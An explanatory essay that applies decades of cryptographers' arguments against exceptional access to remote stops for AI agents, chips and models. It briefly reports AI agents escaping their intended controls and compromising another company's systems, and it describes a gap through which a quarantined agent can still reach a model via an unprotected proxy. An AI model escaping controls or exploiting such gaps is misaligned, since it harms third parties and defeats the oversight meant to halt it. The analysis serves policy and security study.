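# Exceptional-access arguments applied to AI kill switches

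## What is an AI kill switch, and what is exceptional access?

An AI kill switch, or remote stop, is a way to halt an AI system, or the computers it runs on, from a distance and without the user's consent. Exceptional access is a deliberately built-in way for an authorised third party to read data that it otherwise couldn't, typically so that police with a warrant can read an encrypted message. Both are reserved mechanisms, meaning functions that only authorised parties are supposed to be able to use. Since the 1990s, many cryptographers have opposed exceptional access, arguing that attackers will sooner or later use any access built for the police. Critics of AI kill switches now make the same argument about them.

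Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, uses them as its model. American lawmakers have recently proposed requiring AI companies to keep something similar. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objected that it was still unclear who would activate the switch and what it would shut off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is no red button, despite what the name suggests, because a powerful AI system runs across many computers that don't share a single plug. In practice, "kill switch" covers several quite different arrangements.

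### Keys, escrow and access

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can unscramble it. A symmetric system uses the same key to scramble and unscramble the data. A public-key system uses a pair of keys. Anybody can scramble data with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it. Many services combine the two methods by encrypting the message with a symmetric key, encrypting that key with the recipient's public key, and sending the encrypted key along with the message.

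Key escrow means keeping a copy of a decryption key with a third party, who hands it over on lawful request. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that officials and engineers most often suggest. The sender's software encrypts the message's symmetric key twice, once with the recipient's public key and once with an escrow agent's, and sends both encrypted copies with the message. The recipient decrypts the first copy to read the message. If the police obtain the message and a warrant, the agent decrypts the second, and the police can read the text without either correspondent knowing.

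The best-known attempt was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a master key for the government, which Washington promoted in the 1990s. Industry and some American allies resisted, and the push for escrow ended in 2000. Escrow is only one form of exceptional access. A phone maker that can unlock a customer's handset on request also provides it, as does a social network that gives investigators direct access to its data. Abelson and colleagues take the phrase from a 1996 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, where it meant a situation outside "the intended bounds of the original transaction", as when a third person reads a message that two people meant only for each other. Officials who want such access tend to reject the term "back door". James Comey, then director of the FBI, asked for a "front door" with court orders and clear legal guidance. His critics doubted that engineers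 could build a means of access that only people with a court order could use.

A remote stop uses keys for a different purpose, which is to let a machine verify that an order to halt is genuine. Public-key cryptography can do this too, with the roles of the two keys reversed. The authority signs the order with its private key, and the machine checks the signature with the public key. The stop key is whatever secret or credential makes the machine accept the command. It may be a signing key or simply an employee's login.

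Security engineers use "confidentiality" to mean keeping data secret from outsiders, and "availability" to mean keeping a service working for its users. Abelson and colleagues mention two American failures that illustrate the difference. The health insurer Anthem suffered a loss of confidentiality when thieves took the names, addresses, Social Security numbers and other details of 80 million people, and no repair could make that data secret again. Healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website, could serve only a tiny percentage of its users in its first days, a loss of availability that ended once engineers had fixed the site. A stolen decryption key threatens confidentiality first, while a stolen stop key threatens availability.

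### Where a stop can sit

Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a given stop its "intervention owner", and note that this need not be the company that developed or owns the AI. The intervention owner, what the stop affects and how it can be reversed all depend on where the stop is located.

Whoever runs the service through which an AI agent works controls the narrowest kill switches. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own.) Axios reported that Agent Kill Switch, a product of the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, including every agent in it. MuleSoft promoted this range of options at the launch, arguing that on most platforms the only way to stop an agent is to tear down the whole environment in which it runs, along with every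 healthy agent there.

In the set-up described in MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, an AI agent reaches its model through a gateway, the "model proxy", which checks an identity token on incoming requests. Software at the gateway flags suspicious behaviour, such as a leak of personal data or an attempt to gain extra privileges. An employee with the right permissions must review the flags and decide to quarantine the agent before the gateway refuses its identity. To undo the stop, an employee selects "Restore Model Access", and MuleSoft advertises that the agent then returns to the exact state it held before, so that a mistaken quarantine wastes only seconds. MuleSoft also promises that no proxy in the system will carry a quarantined agent's traffic. That is true only if the customer's administrators have attached the kill-switch policy to each proxy separately. A quarantined agent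 can still reach a model through any unprotected proxy to which it has a route.

AI developers have their own kill switches, and people may not operate them for much longer. OpenAI rebuilt its procedures after some of its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. An AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous-looking activity, and they must pause that activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Axios quotes the company as aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

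A data-centre operator has less precise controls. It can disconnect one chip or the entire building, and a network operator can block one address or many. This affects whatever is running there, including the work of customers who have nothing to do with the incident. Reversing the stop means reconnecting the machines and restarting the interrupted work, which is easy for a website but harder for a long computation whose progress was not saved. There may also be legal conditions. A British amendment, which the government has not endorsed, would let a minister order such a closure and would require safeguards before the data centre resumed, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

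A kill switch can also be built into a chip as a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates a device) that reports on, limits or halts the chip's use. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would not run without an "operating license". HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar scheme in which a co-processor holds a cryptographic certificate that a regulator may have to renew periodically. Whoever issues the licences can stop a chip by revoking its licence or declining to renew it. The issuer can do this to one chip or to every chip with the mechanism, and can reverse it by issuing a new licence. Axios notes that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank thought they would need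 hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them.

Designers could put the licence check into the chip's circuits instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty such mechanisms, describes small blocks of circuitry that hold a usage allowance, which runs down as the chip computes. The licence issuer again controls the stop, and a new licence again restores service. If the stop itself has a flaw, a manufacturer can usually send out corrected firmware, but Abelson and colleagues, writing about phones, warned that repairing security flaws in hardware already in use is expensive and often infeasible. On-chip metering of this kind has no working prototype, so the question is theoretical for now.

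Finally, a government can order a company to suspend access to a model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available.

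Restoring access also depended on the department. On 30 June the company announced that the department had lifted the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and by the next day Fable 5 was available worldwide again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The stop had lasted over two weeks, compared with the few seconds that MuleSoft advertises. It involved only a letter and a company able to switch off its own product, with no special circuit or government-held stop key.

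The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (H.R. 9917), would turn this kind of order into a standing power. Large AI companies would have to be able to suspend a single account, end user access, stop a model from producing output, and shut the system down. After certain grave incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

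All these stops follow one of two designs. In a command-to-stop design, the machine runs until it receives a valid order to halt. MuleSoft's quarantine and the June directive are examples. In a permission-to-run design, the machine halts unless it keeps receiving valid, expiring licences, as with a chip whose licence needs regular renewal.

### The claim at issue

The claim is that attackers will eventually reach any mechanism reserved for authorised parties. Reaching it means making it work without authority, by stealing the key, finding a flaw that makes the key unnecessary, or tricking or bribing someone who holds it. An operator who stops the wrong agent by mistake is not an attacker, and neither is a minister who lawfully holds the power but uses it for an improper purpose. Both cause a false stop, which is a halt that someone triggers without authority, by mistake or for an improper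 purpose. But a history of break-ins is poor evidence about either case.

The words "will in time" leave room for three readings, and people on both sides slide between them.

On the strongest reading, attackers will reach every such mechanism if given enough time. The conclusion of *Keys under doormats*, which the Internet Society quoted in support, comes closest to this when it warns that exceptional access "will open doors" to criminals and hostile states. Even so, *Keys under doormats* presents only the opportunity for intrusion as certain, not intrusion itself. A single mechanism that attackers never reached while it existed would refute the strongest reading, if anyone could be sure that no intrusion had gone unnoticed.

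A weaker reading is that a breach is likely at some point during the years a system is in service. Abelson and colleagues often write this way, for instance when they call new access requirements "likely to introduce unanticipated, hard to detect security flaws". A flaw is not yet a break-in, so this too falls a little short of the claim. Testing the claim would require a breach rate, based on how many reserved mechanisms attackers have reached and how many have existed, including those that never made the news.

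The weakest reading is only that a reserved mechanism adds risk. The same paper argues that giving thousands of law enforcement agencies access will "necessarily increase the risk" of intruders hijacking it, a claim that leaves the size of the increase unstated. This reading is very hard to deny, since adding a remote stop to a system normally gives attackers another target. But it does little to settle whether to add one, because being able to halt a dangerous system might justify a small added risk but not a large one.

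An example shows how easy it is to confuse these readings. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 1 per cent chance of reaching a particular mechanism each year, independently of other years. The chance that they reach it at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a hundred. It approaches certainty only as *n* grows without limit, and no AI chip stays in service for a century. With twenty separate mechanisms at the same odds, the chance that attackers reach at least one within ten years is about 87 per cent. It can therefore be very likely that someone will break into at least one of these systems, but unlikely that anyone will break into a particular one.

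## What did the cryptographers argue against exceptional access?

*Keys under doormats* presents the cryptographers' case most fully. Its fifteen authors included Whitfield Diffie, who created public-key cryptography with Martin Hellman in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, who co-invented RSA, one of the best-known public-key systems. They wrote it after Comey and David Cameron, then the British prime minister, had called for police access to encrypted messages. Most of their colleagues agreed with them. In *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, Schneier (2019) wrote that "pretty much all technologists" in computer security and cryptography did, though he was one of the fifteen and so not a neutral observer.

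Abelson and colleagues asked whether engineers could give police with a warrant a way to read messages without opening large security holes for everyone else. They did not dispute that police may have good reason to read them.

1. Access would reverse good practice. Engineers now delete keys soon after use, and they use a single short-lived key both to hide a message and to prove that it is genuine. Access for a third party means keeping keys for longer, or handing over a key that can also forge messages.
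2. Access would make systems more complex, and complex systems have more flaws. Because police would use the feature in secret, engineers would also find it harder to test.
3. Access would create concentrated targets. Police want data quickly, so whoever holds the keys could not keep them offline or split them among several people.
4. Nobody has a workable answer to the question of which governments would get access.

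Conclusion: exceptional access would add serious security risks, and legislators should reject it unless its supporters produce a concrete proposal that outsiders can examine.

### The steps in detail

Forward secrecy means using short-lived keys and then deleting them, so that a key stolen later does not open earlier messages. Two devices agree on a new key for each exchange and use their long-term keys only to prove who they are. Someone who breaks into the service can read messages sent between the break-in and its discovery, but not older ones. An escrow agent, however, needs a key that still opens old messages. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that if police want to look back one year, a year's worth of data is at risk. They knew of no method of third-party escrow that was compatible with forward secrecy.

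Many services also use authenticated encryption, in which one temporary key both hides a message and lets the recipient check that nobody has altered it. Anyone given that key to read a message can also forge messages that seem to come from the sender. Designers could go back to using separate keys for the two jobs, as in the 1990s, but this would double the computation and leave more room for mistakes.

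The cryptographers based their argument about complexity on experience. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol for authenticating computers in 1978, and Gavin Lowe found a flaw in it seventeen years later. Heartbleed, a bug in the software that about two-thirds of websites used for secure connections, came from a single missing check. It went unnoticed for two years and left 17 per cent of websites open to data theft. An access requirement would involve hundreds of thousands of developers, many of whom lack a telephone company's resources for managing such flaws. But the software with the Heartbleed bug had no access feature, so the bug is evidence that security code is hard to write, and how much worse access would make things can only be inferred.

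A key that opens everyone's messages is a concentrated target, because it is so valuable to a thief. Security engineers normally keep such a key offline, or split it so that several people must cooperate to use it. Abelson and colleagues thought that the police demand for rapid access would make both precautions impractical. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly police need access. They need the key at once to listen to a live call, but they can wait to open a phone in an evidence locker, and later designers made use of that.

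Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access. They asked whether a British developer whose app has users in China must also give the Chinese police access, and whether French and German companies would use a product that let the US government read their data. Giving each country its own key would not solve the problem, because that key would not open the phones that travellers bring from abroad, which are often the ones terrorism investigators want.

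### How much the argument claims

Abelson and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee police access without "serious risk that criminal intruders will gain the same access". This fits only the weaker readings of the claim that attackers will eventually reach any reserved mechanism. They could point to some real intrusions, including the tapping of Greek ministers' phones through a built-in interception feature. Their main recommendation, though, was that anyone proposing a rule should first publish technical requirements that industry, academics and the public could check for weaknesses and hidden costs. They ended with a long list of questions for legislators, such as who would be liable if a faulty access feature exposed everyone's data, and under what conditions the programme would end.

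One of those questions is what would happen "when (not if)" critical secrets such as the private keys came out. Here the cryptographers assumed a leak that the rest of the paper treats only as a serious risk, though the scheme they had in mind involved thousands of police forces in many countries.

They also compared guaranteed access to a requirement that all aeroplanes can be controlled from the ground, which is close to a remote stop. Ground control might help against a hijacker or a suicidal pilot, but they thought its complexity, cost and risks were so great that nobody really takes the idea seriously. They did not analyse ground control further, so the comparison illustrates their view but adds no evidence for it.

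### The 1997 report

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) had argued much of this eighteen years before *Keys under doormats*, which all eleven of them also signed. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, they called systems with a recovery feature "inherently less secure, more costly, and more difficult to use" than similar systems without one.

In 1997, American regulations required an escrow agent to answer police requests within two hours, at any time of day. In that time, its staff would have to confirm the identity of an officer from any of over 17,000 American agencies, authenticate the court order, check whose data it covered and for what period, recover the key, and send it securely. Abelson and colleagues did not think splitting the key would solve the problem, because a system able to assemble the pieces that quickly would itself be a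 target, and so would the assembled key.

The cryptographers used stronger language here than in 2015, calling it "inevitable" that a global system would be more vulnerable to fraudulent requests, would sometimes give out the wrong key, and would "otherwise compromise security from time to time". This is a modest claim about a system with thousands of agents and millions of users, and it proves little about one well-guarded key.

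The 1997 report also compares theft from a certification authority, a body that vouches for other people's public keys, with theft from an escrow agent. If a thief takes the authority's signing key, the only direct damage is forged certificates, while a theft from an escrow agent could expose the secrets of every user who relied on that agent. The eleven saw no reason for anyone to keep copies of signing keys, a category that includes keys that sign stop orders, because someone who loses a signing key can revoke it and get a new one with the same rights.

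### The Clipper Chip and its flaw

The dispute grew out of the Clipper Chip, a tamper-resistant chip that the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. It contained Skipjack, a secret cipher from the US National Security Agency (NSA). AT&T had planned to sell an encrypting telephone without key escrow, but the government persuaded the company to use Clipper instead and agreed to buy a significant number of the phones at over $1,000 each. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that no other company ever produced a full product based on the system.

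Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the conversation's key encrypted with a second key unique to that chip (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits). A checksum is a short number computed from other data so that the receiver can detect tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with a key common to all the chips. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's unique key. Police who had intercepted a conversation would read the serial number, get both halves of that chip's key from the agencies, and combine them to recover the conversation's key.

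Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wondered how the chip forced people to send this block. The NSA gave him a prototype card to test and agreed that he could publish the results. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Blaze reported that a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block, but could not verify that the block held the real key because it lacked the sender's unique key. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, which a random block passes once in 65,536 attempts on average. Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so in about 42 minutes a user could expect to find a block that passed the check without holding the real key.

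That was too slow for a telephone call but tolerable for email or stored files. A user who did this could use the NSA's strong cipher, avoid the wiretap, and still communicate with people who followed the rules.

Blaze wrote that none of his methods would let an attacker read encrypted traffic, and that in some sense they made users safer by removing the access field as a point of attack. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had issued the standard, quoted him on the first point in its own defence, in *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*.

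Ferguson (1994), in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, forwarded a longer NIST fact sheet to a mailing list. According to the fact sheet, the designers had understood the weakness from the start. Industry had opposed any checksum because transmission errors could then make the device difficult to use, and accepted one only if the whole block stayed within 128 bits. The serial number had meanwhile grown from 25 to 32 bits to make room for several manufacturers, which left 16 bits for the checksum. NIST considered this adequate for telephones, and the NSA added further safeguards to the production version of the card.

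So Clipper is a poor example of outsiders gaining access to reserved mechanisms. Blaze showed that a user could evade the mechanism, and that a very capable agency had accepted a weak safeguard under ordinary engineering and commercial pressure. His method would not have helped a thief steal an escrowed key or read a stranger's messages. With an AI kill switch, the equivalent would be an operator disabling the stop on his own machines, which would leave a dangerous system running. An intruder halting someone else's machines would be a different failure, because it would stop a system that should have stayed on.

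The cryptographers have not always separated evidence that escrow is hard to build properly from evidence that escrowed keys leak. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues warned that any escrow system probably contains weaknesses through which unauthorised people could recover data. They called this "not an abstract concern" and gave failures in the Clipper standard as their example. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues cited Blaze's paper as support for saying that escrow proposals of the 1990s had "major flaws that could be exploited". Blaze, who signed both, had carefully specified in his own paper who could exploit the flaws he found. His finding is good evidence that escrow is hard to build properly, but not that escrowed keys leak.

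Blaze thought that Clipper's key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. The growing database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers, and the chip required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt at almost no cost. He also thought that police had coped well without escrow. In 1992 an FBI unit had predicted that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible. Yet in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. These figures are less reassuring now, because they predate the spread of default encryption on phones and messaging apps.

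### Replies about locked phones

By 2018 several people had responded to the demand for concrete proposals. That year the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published a committee report on encryption. The committee accepted that access weakens security and that a lack of access hampers investigations, each to some degree. It gave decision-makers questions to ask about any proposal and did not choose a side. The committee's position is a useful correction to the view that security is all or nothing, but it is not a finding that safe access is possible. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues noted that the committee was not set up to evaluate technical approaches and did not do so.

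They evaluated the technical details of one approach themselves. Ray Ozzie, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, had proposed a design for unlocking phones already in police possession. The phone encrypts its own passcode with the manufacturer's public key. Police with a warrant send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which decrypts it with its private key and sends back what they need to open the phone. The phone then permanently disables itself so that nobody can alter its memory.

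Unlike Clipper's designers, Ozzie trusted companies rather than the government with the keys. He had worked at Lotus, IBM and Microsoft and knew how large technology firms managed their keys, according to the Wired journalist Steven Levy in *Can This System of Unlocking Phones Crack the Crypto War?* (2018). His trust has some basis, because a phone maker already guards a signing key that a thief could use to send malicious updates to its customers' phones. If it can protect that key, perhaps it can protect another.

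Cryptographers answered in Ars Technica's *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* (2018) that a manufacturer would use its access key much more often than its signing key, and that frequent use makes a key much harder to protect. The manufacturer would also have to authenticate requests from about 15,000 police agencies in the United States alone.

The design also had a flaw, which the cryptographer Eran Tromer found at a meeting at Columbia University. An attacker could in some circumstances pass off one phone as another, and so trick the police into obtaining the means to unlock a phone that the police did not have. A small group of specialists, some of them eminent, had missed the flaw when Ozzie presented the design to them earlier. Ozzie felt he had begun to change the debate, but Steven Bellovin, a Columbia computer scientist who attended the meeting, wrote in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) that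 one could draw the opposite conclusion.

Bellovin's conclusion is reasonable if it means that experts overlook flaws in access schemes even when looking for them, but it would go too far as a claim about all designs. Tromer found the problem before anyone had put the scheme into phones. Outside review is meant to catch flaws at that stage, and a later version might fix this one.

In 2018 Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a design that relied on delay. It would release a phone's passcode only to someone who had kept physical hold of the phone for a long period, on the order of days, and who also had the manufacturer's authorisation for that particular device. A thief who stole the manufacturer's secrets still could not open phones remotely or in large numbers. The design addresses the argument about speed, because police who hold a phone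 can wait. Abelson and colleagues had objected in 2015 to any scheme that leaves the manufacturer guarding sensitive keys for years. That objection still applies to Savage's design, but the danger is much smaller when a thief needs both the key and several days alone with each phone.

### Replies about messages

The most detailed official reply on messaging came from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), they conceded that government-controlled global key escrow would be "a catastrophically dumb solution" for messaging services and that police could not expect access every time. They also rejected the idea that governments should hack suspects' devices instead, because agencies would then have to hoard software flaws that others might find.

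But they objected to calling a system either secure or insecure. People who use a messaging app already trust the company to write decent code, protect its signing keys and correctly report who is in a conversation. They thought an access method that did not fundamentally change this trust should be acceptable. They suggested that the company could silently add a police participant to a chat or call. The messages would remain encrypted from end to end, with one extra "end". Someone at the company would have to act on each authorised request, which would limit the scale of use.

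This avoids much of the 2015 argument, because no agency holds a master key and a participant who joins a conversation today need not receive a key to last year's messages.

Susan Landau, another of the fifteen, admired Levy and Robinson's principles but objected to their plan. In *Exceptional Access* (2018), she argued that a company could add a silent listener only by hiding how its system works or by showing users a false list of participants. Levy and Robinson had called their method no more intrusive than the crocodile clips police once attached to telephone lines. Landau replied that telephone companies had never promised end-to-end encryption, whose purpose is to keep a silent listener out. She also expected the change to complicate how devices negotiate keys, which raises the risk of error.

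A coalition of civil-society groups, companies and security researchers developed the objection in *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019). To hide the extra participant from one suspect, a company would have to rewrite the app that all its customers use, and any mistake in the new code could expose all of them. Other governments could then demand the same function. The signatories worried about police officers as well as hackers. In one American case they mentioned, 104 officers from 18 agencies had looked up a former policewoman's driving-licence record 425 times.

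The signatories also acknowledged that users of these apps have to trust the company to deliver the right keys, which was Levy and Robinson's starting point, and that Landau's point about key negotiation depends on how each app works. The remaining disagreement is about whether a power that a company could already abuse becomes more dangerous once it is a working feature. It very probably does, because staff then have a ready-made tool and governments know they can ask for it. Neither side estimated how much more dangerous it becomes. Squires, a Home Office director, wrote in *Written testimony of Chloe Squires* that the British government kept the six principles as the basis of its dealings with technology companies.

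In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace tried to find common ground. Its members included Landau and several former senior officials. The group set aside live communications and identified seized phones as the most promising subject for further discussion, but it endorsed no particular design. The cryptographers in the group could agree that a proposal about phones deserved study without agreeing that it would be safe.

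### Where the dispute stands

The argument has since moved from designs to government orders. In February 2025 the press revealed that the British government had secretly ordered Apple, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, to provide access to cloud data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that leaves Apple without a key to most of a customer's stored data. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain and brought a legal challenge. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a second order, limited to British users.

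The affair supports the worry about jurisdiction, since one government's order reached other countries' citizens and a second government intervened. It provides no evidence of how soon thieves would have found a way in, because Apple withdrew the feature instead of building access to it. The order's secrecy also prevented the kind of outside review that Abelson and colleagues had asked for in 2015 and that Levy and Robinson had accepted in their principles.

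The European Union has moved more slowly. In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap on lawful access to data that scheduled a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026. The second roadmap is meant to identify and assess technical ways for police to reach encrypted data without weakening cybersecurity or fundamental rights. This follows the order the cryptographers had recommended ten years earlier, with the technical assessment done before any legal duty is imposed.

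## Who has turned the argument against remote stop switches?

*Keys under doormats* has fifteen authors, two of whom had worried about remote off switches years earlier. Bruce Schneier wrote about off switches in consumer gadgets in 2008, and Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, wrote about those in electricity meters in 2010. Nvidia, the chip designer, used the argument against AI kill switches in 2025.

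### Cars, cameras and electricity meters

Schneier's essay *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch* (2008) began with products that were about to go on sale or had only been proposed. OnStar would soon let American police shut off a car's engine remotely. Microsoft had applied for a patent on "Digital Manners Policies", under which phones and cameras would respond to commands broadcast by the place they were in. A concert hall could silence phones, for example, and a museum could stop cameras from taking pictures.

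Schneier thought remote limits on devices would require a nearly flawless hierarchy of authority, spread across devices from many manufacturers. He asked who would get the power to limit other people's devices, whether owners could override the limits, and whether the people with that power could then override the owners. A burglar might use a no-photography order to blind a security camera, and police officers might use one to avoid being filmed. Schneier took it for granted that any special police controllers that worked on everyone's devices would "inevitably fall into the wrong hands".

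That is the strongest reading of the claim, and Schneier's main evidence for it was the poor record of copy protection on music and films. But people who break copy protection usually own the device and have it at home. They are evading a restriction, as Blaze did with Clipper, not switching off a stranger's machine. Schneier also made an exception for closed, specialised systems such as OnStar, aircraft electronics and military hardware, where he thought remote control was comparatively easy to secure. A data centre that one company runs on one kind of chip is closer to those than to a theatre full of assorted phones. Chips that a manufacturer sells to thousands of buyers around the world are somewhere in between.

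A national network of electricity meters is also fairly closed and specialised, yet it alarmed Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Shailendra Fuloria. In *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), they noted that the world's utilities were starting to install hundreds of millions of "smart" meters with a remote off switch. The utilities mainly wanted the switch so that they could remotely move customers who had stopped paying to a prepayment tariff. They also planned to use it for cheap tariffs that allow interruptions, and for rolling power cuts during shortages.

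Anderson and Fuloria argued that cutting off a country's electricity would be one of the most effective ways for a hostile government or terrorist group to harm it, because almost everything else stops soon afterwards. They called this "the cyber equivalent of a nuclear strike". Before the meters, an attacker would have had to target power stations or the grid, which their operators defended increasingly well. The meters offered a way round those defences. Each one would cut the supply on command, accept remote software updates, and use cryptographic keys to authenticate both. An attacker who took over the utility's control centre, or the meters themselves, could therefore black out a large area, and a software error could do the same.

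They didn't conclude that utilities must give up the switch, although Anderson doubted that the case for it was good enough. They suggested several safeguards:

- Shared control, as with nuclear weapons, would mean that no one party could issue the command alone.
- Backup keys would let the utility recover if someone compromised the main ones.
- A rate limit would cap how many homes anyone could cut off within a given time.
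- A local override would let people restore their own supply.

They wanted governments and utilities to discuss all this before the mass installation, since replacing millions of meters afterwards would be slow and expensive.

Of the cryptographers' objections to escrow, the one about concentrated targets applies most directly to remote stop switches. Anderson and Fuloria added a point about scale, that a utility would be connecting a debt-collection tool to an electricity supply the whole country depends on. They didn't estimate the probability of a break-in, but even a small chance of a national blackout could outweigh the savings on debt collection.

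The argument applies well to an AI kill switch that could halt every chip of a certain type, but hardly at all to one that quarantines a single agent. An AI kill switch could also justify accepting more risk, because its supporters hope to prevent a disaster, whereas the meter switch saved utilities some trouble and money.

### What Nvidia was responding to

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use for advanced AI. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post opposing kill switches while the company was under pressure from the US and Chinese governments.

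Smugglers had been getting around U.S. restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. In response, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that no export-controlled AI chip leave the country without a means of verifying its location. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

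A location check becomes a kill switch only if someone adds a rule that the chip halts when the check fails. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early. Someone who extracted the chip's signing key might make the chip appear to be elsewhere, but couldn't use that key to turn it off.

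The bill left room for such a rule. It directed the department to study other mechanisms, including ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function. Foster had also told Reuters that he wanted regulators to find a way to keep chips without a proper export licence from starting up, which would be a permission-to-run design. So Reber was responding to a real proposal, although the bill's firm requirement was for location checks. The bill was not law when he wrote.

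The Chinese government feared that Nvidia's H20 chip, which was designed for China to comply with American export rules, already had a kill switch. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged "backdoor" risks. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chip tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that there was one.

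### Nvidia's argument

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* appeared within a week of the summons. In it, Reber wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He began with the machines that contain the chips, from MRI scanners and air-traffic radar to casino machines, and called a built-in way to disable the chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Governments and industry had rushed to fix Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let programs read data they shouldn't, and Reber thought it would be perverse to add a new vulnerability on purpose.

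He cited Clipper as historical evidence. He wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let malicious people "tamper with the software", that the system had created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and that the government's access had undermined users' confidence.

The first of these is misleading, because the flaw Blaze found let Clipper's own users evade the wiretap. The worry about central weaknesses is reasonable, but nobody is known to have stolen Clipper's escrowed keys, so the episode can't show how likely a theft is. The claim about lost confidence has better support. Clipper found few buyers, and Nvidia had reason to fear the same for a chip that the US government could switch off.

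Reber's main security argument was that kill switches create "single points of failure", parts whose breakdown brings down the whole system. Cryptographers make the same argument about concentrated targets, but their concern is confidentiality, while Reber's is availability. His argument applies if one key controls every chip, but much less if several people must approve an order or each data centre has its own switch. Reber didn't discuss who would hold the keys or how an attacker might get them, so his argument is strongest against the single-key design.

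Reber said little about the cryptographers' other premises. Forward secrecy has no obvious counterpart here, because halting a chip doesn't require anyone to keep keys to old messages. Complexity does have one, since a remote stop needs extra code and circuitry that could contain mistakes, but he mentioned only that a flaw in hardware would be permanent.

The most surprising omission from Reber's argument is jurisdiction. Abelson and colleagues had asked which governments would get access to a product sold around the world, and Nvidia was facing that question when Reber wrote. He touched on it only by warning that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Nvidia hoped to sell to both the United States and China, and may have found it awkward to say more.

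Reber also compared a kill switch to a car that the dealer can still immobilise from a distance after selling it, "just in case they decide you shouldn't be driving". The concern here is that the dealer, who is authorised to use the switch, might use it badly. That is a reasonable objection to a kill switch, but it is separate from the claim that outsiders will get in, and neither Clipper nor Spectre is evidence for this objection.

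Some supporters of kill switches had pointed out that phones already have features for finding or wiping them remotely. Reber replied that these are optional software under the user's control. That distinction is valid for consent, and by the definition used here a stop that the user has chosen isn't a kill switch. It matters less for security, because a thief who gets into the owner's account can wipe the phone whether or not the owner chose the feature. But the owner can turn off optional software or install a corrected version, while a function in the circuits may stay there for the life of the chip.

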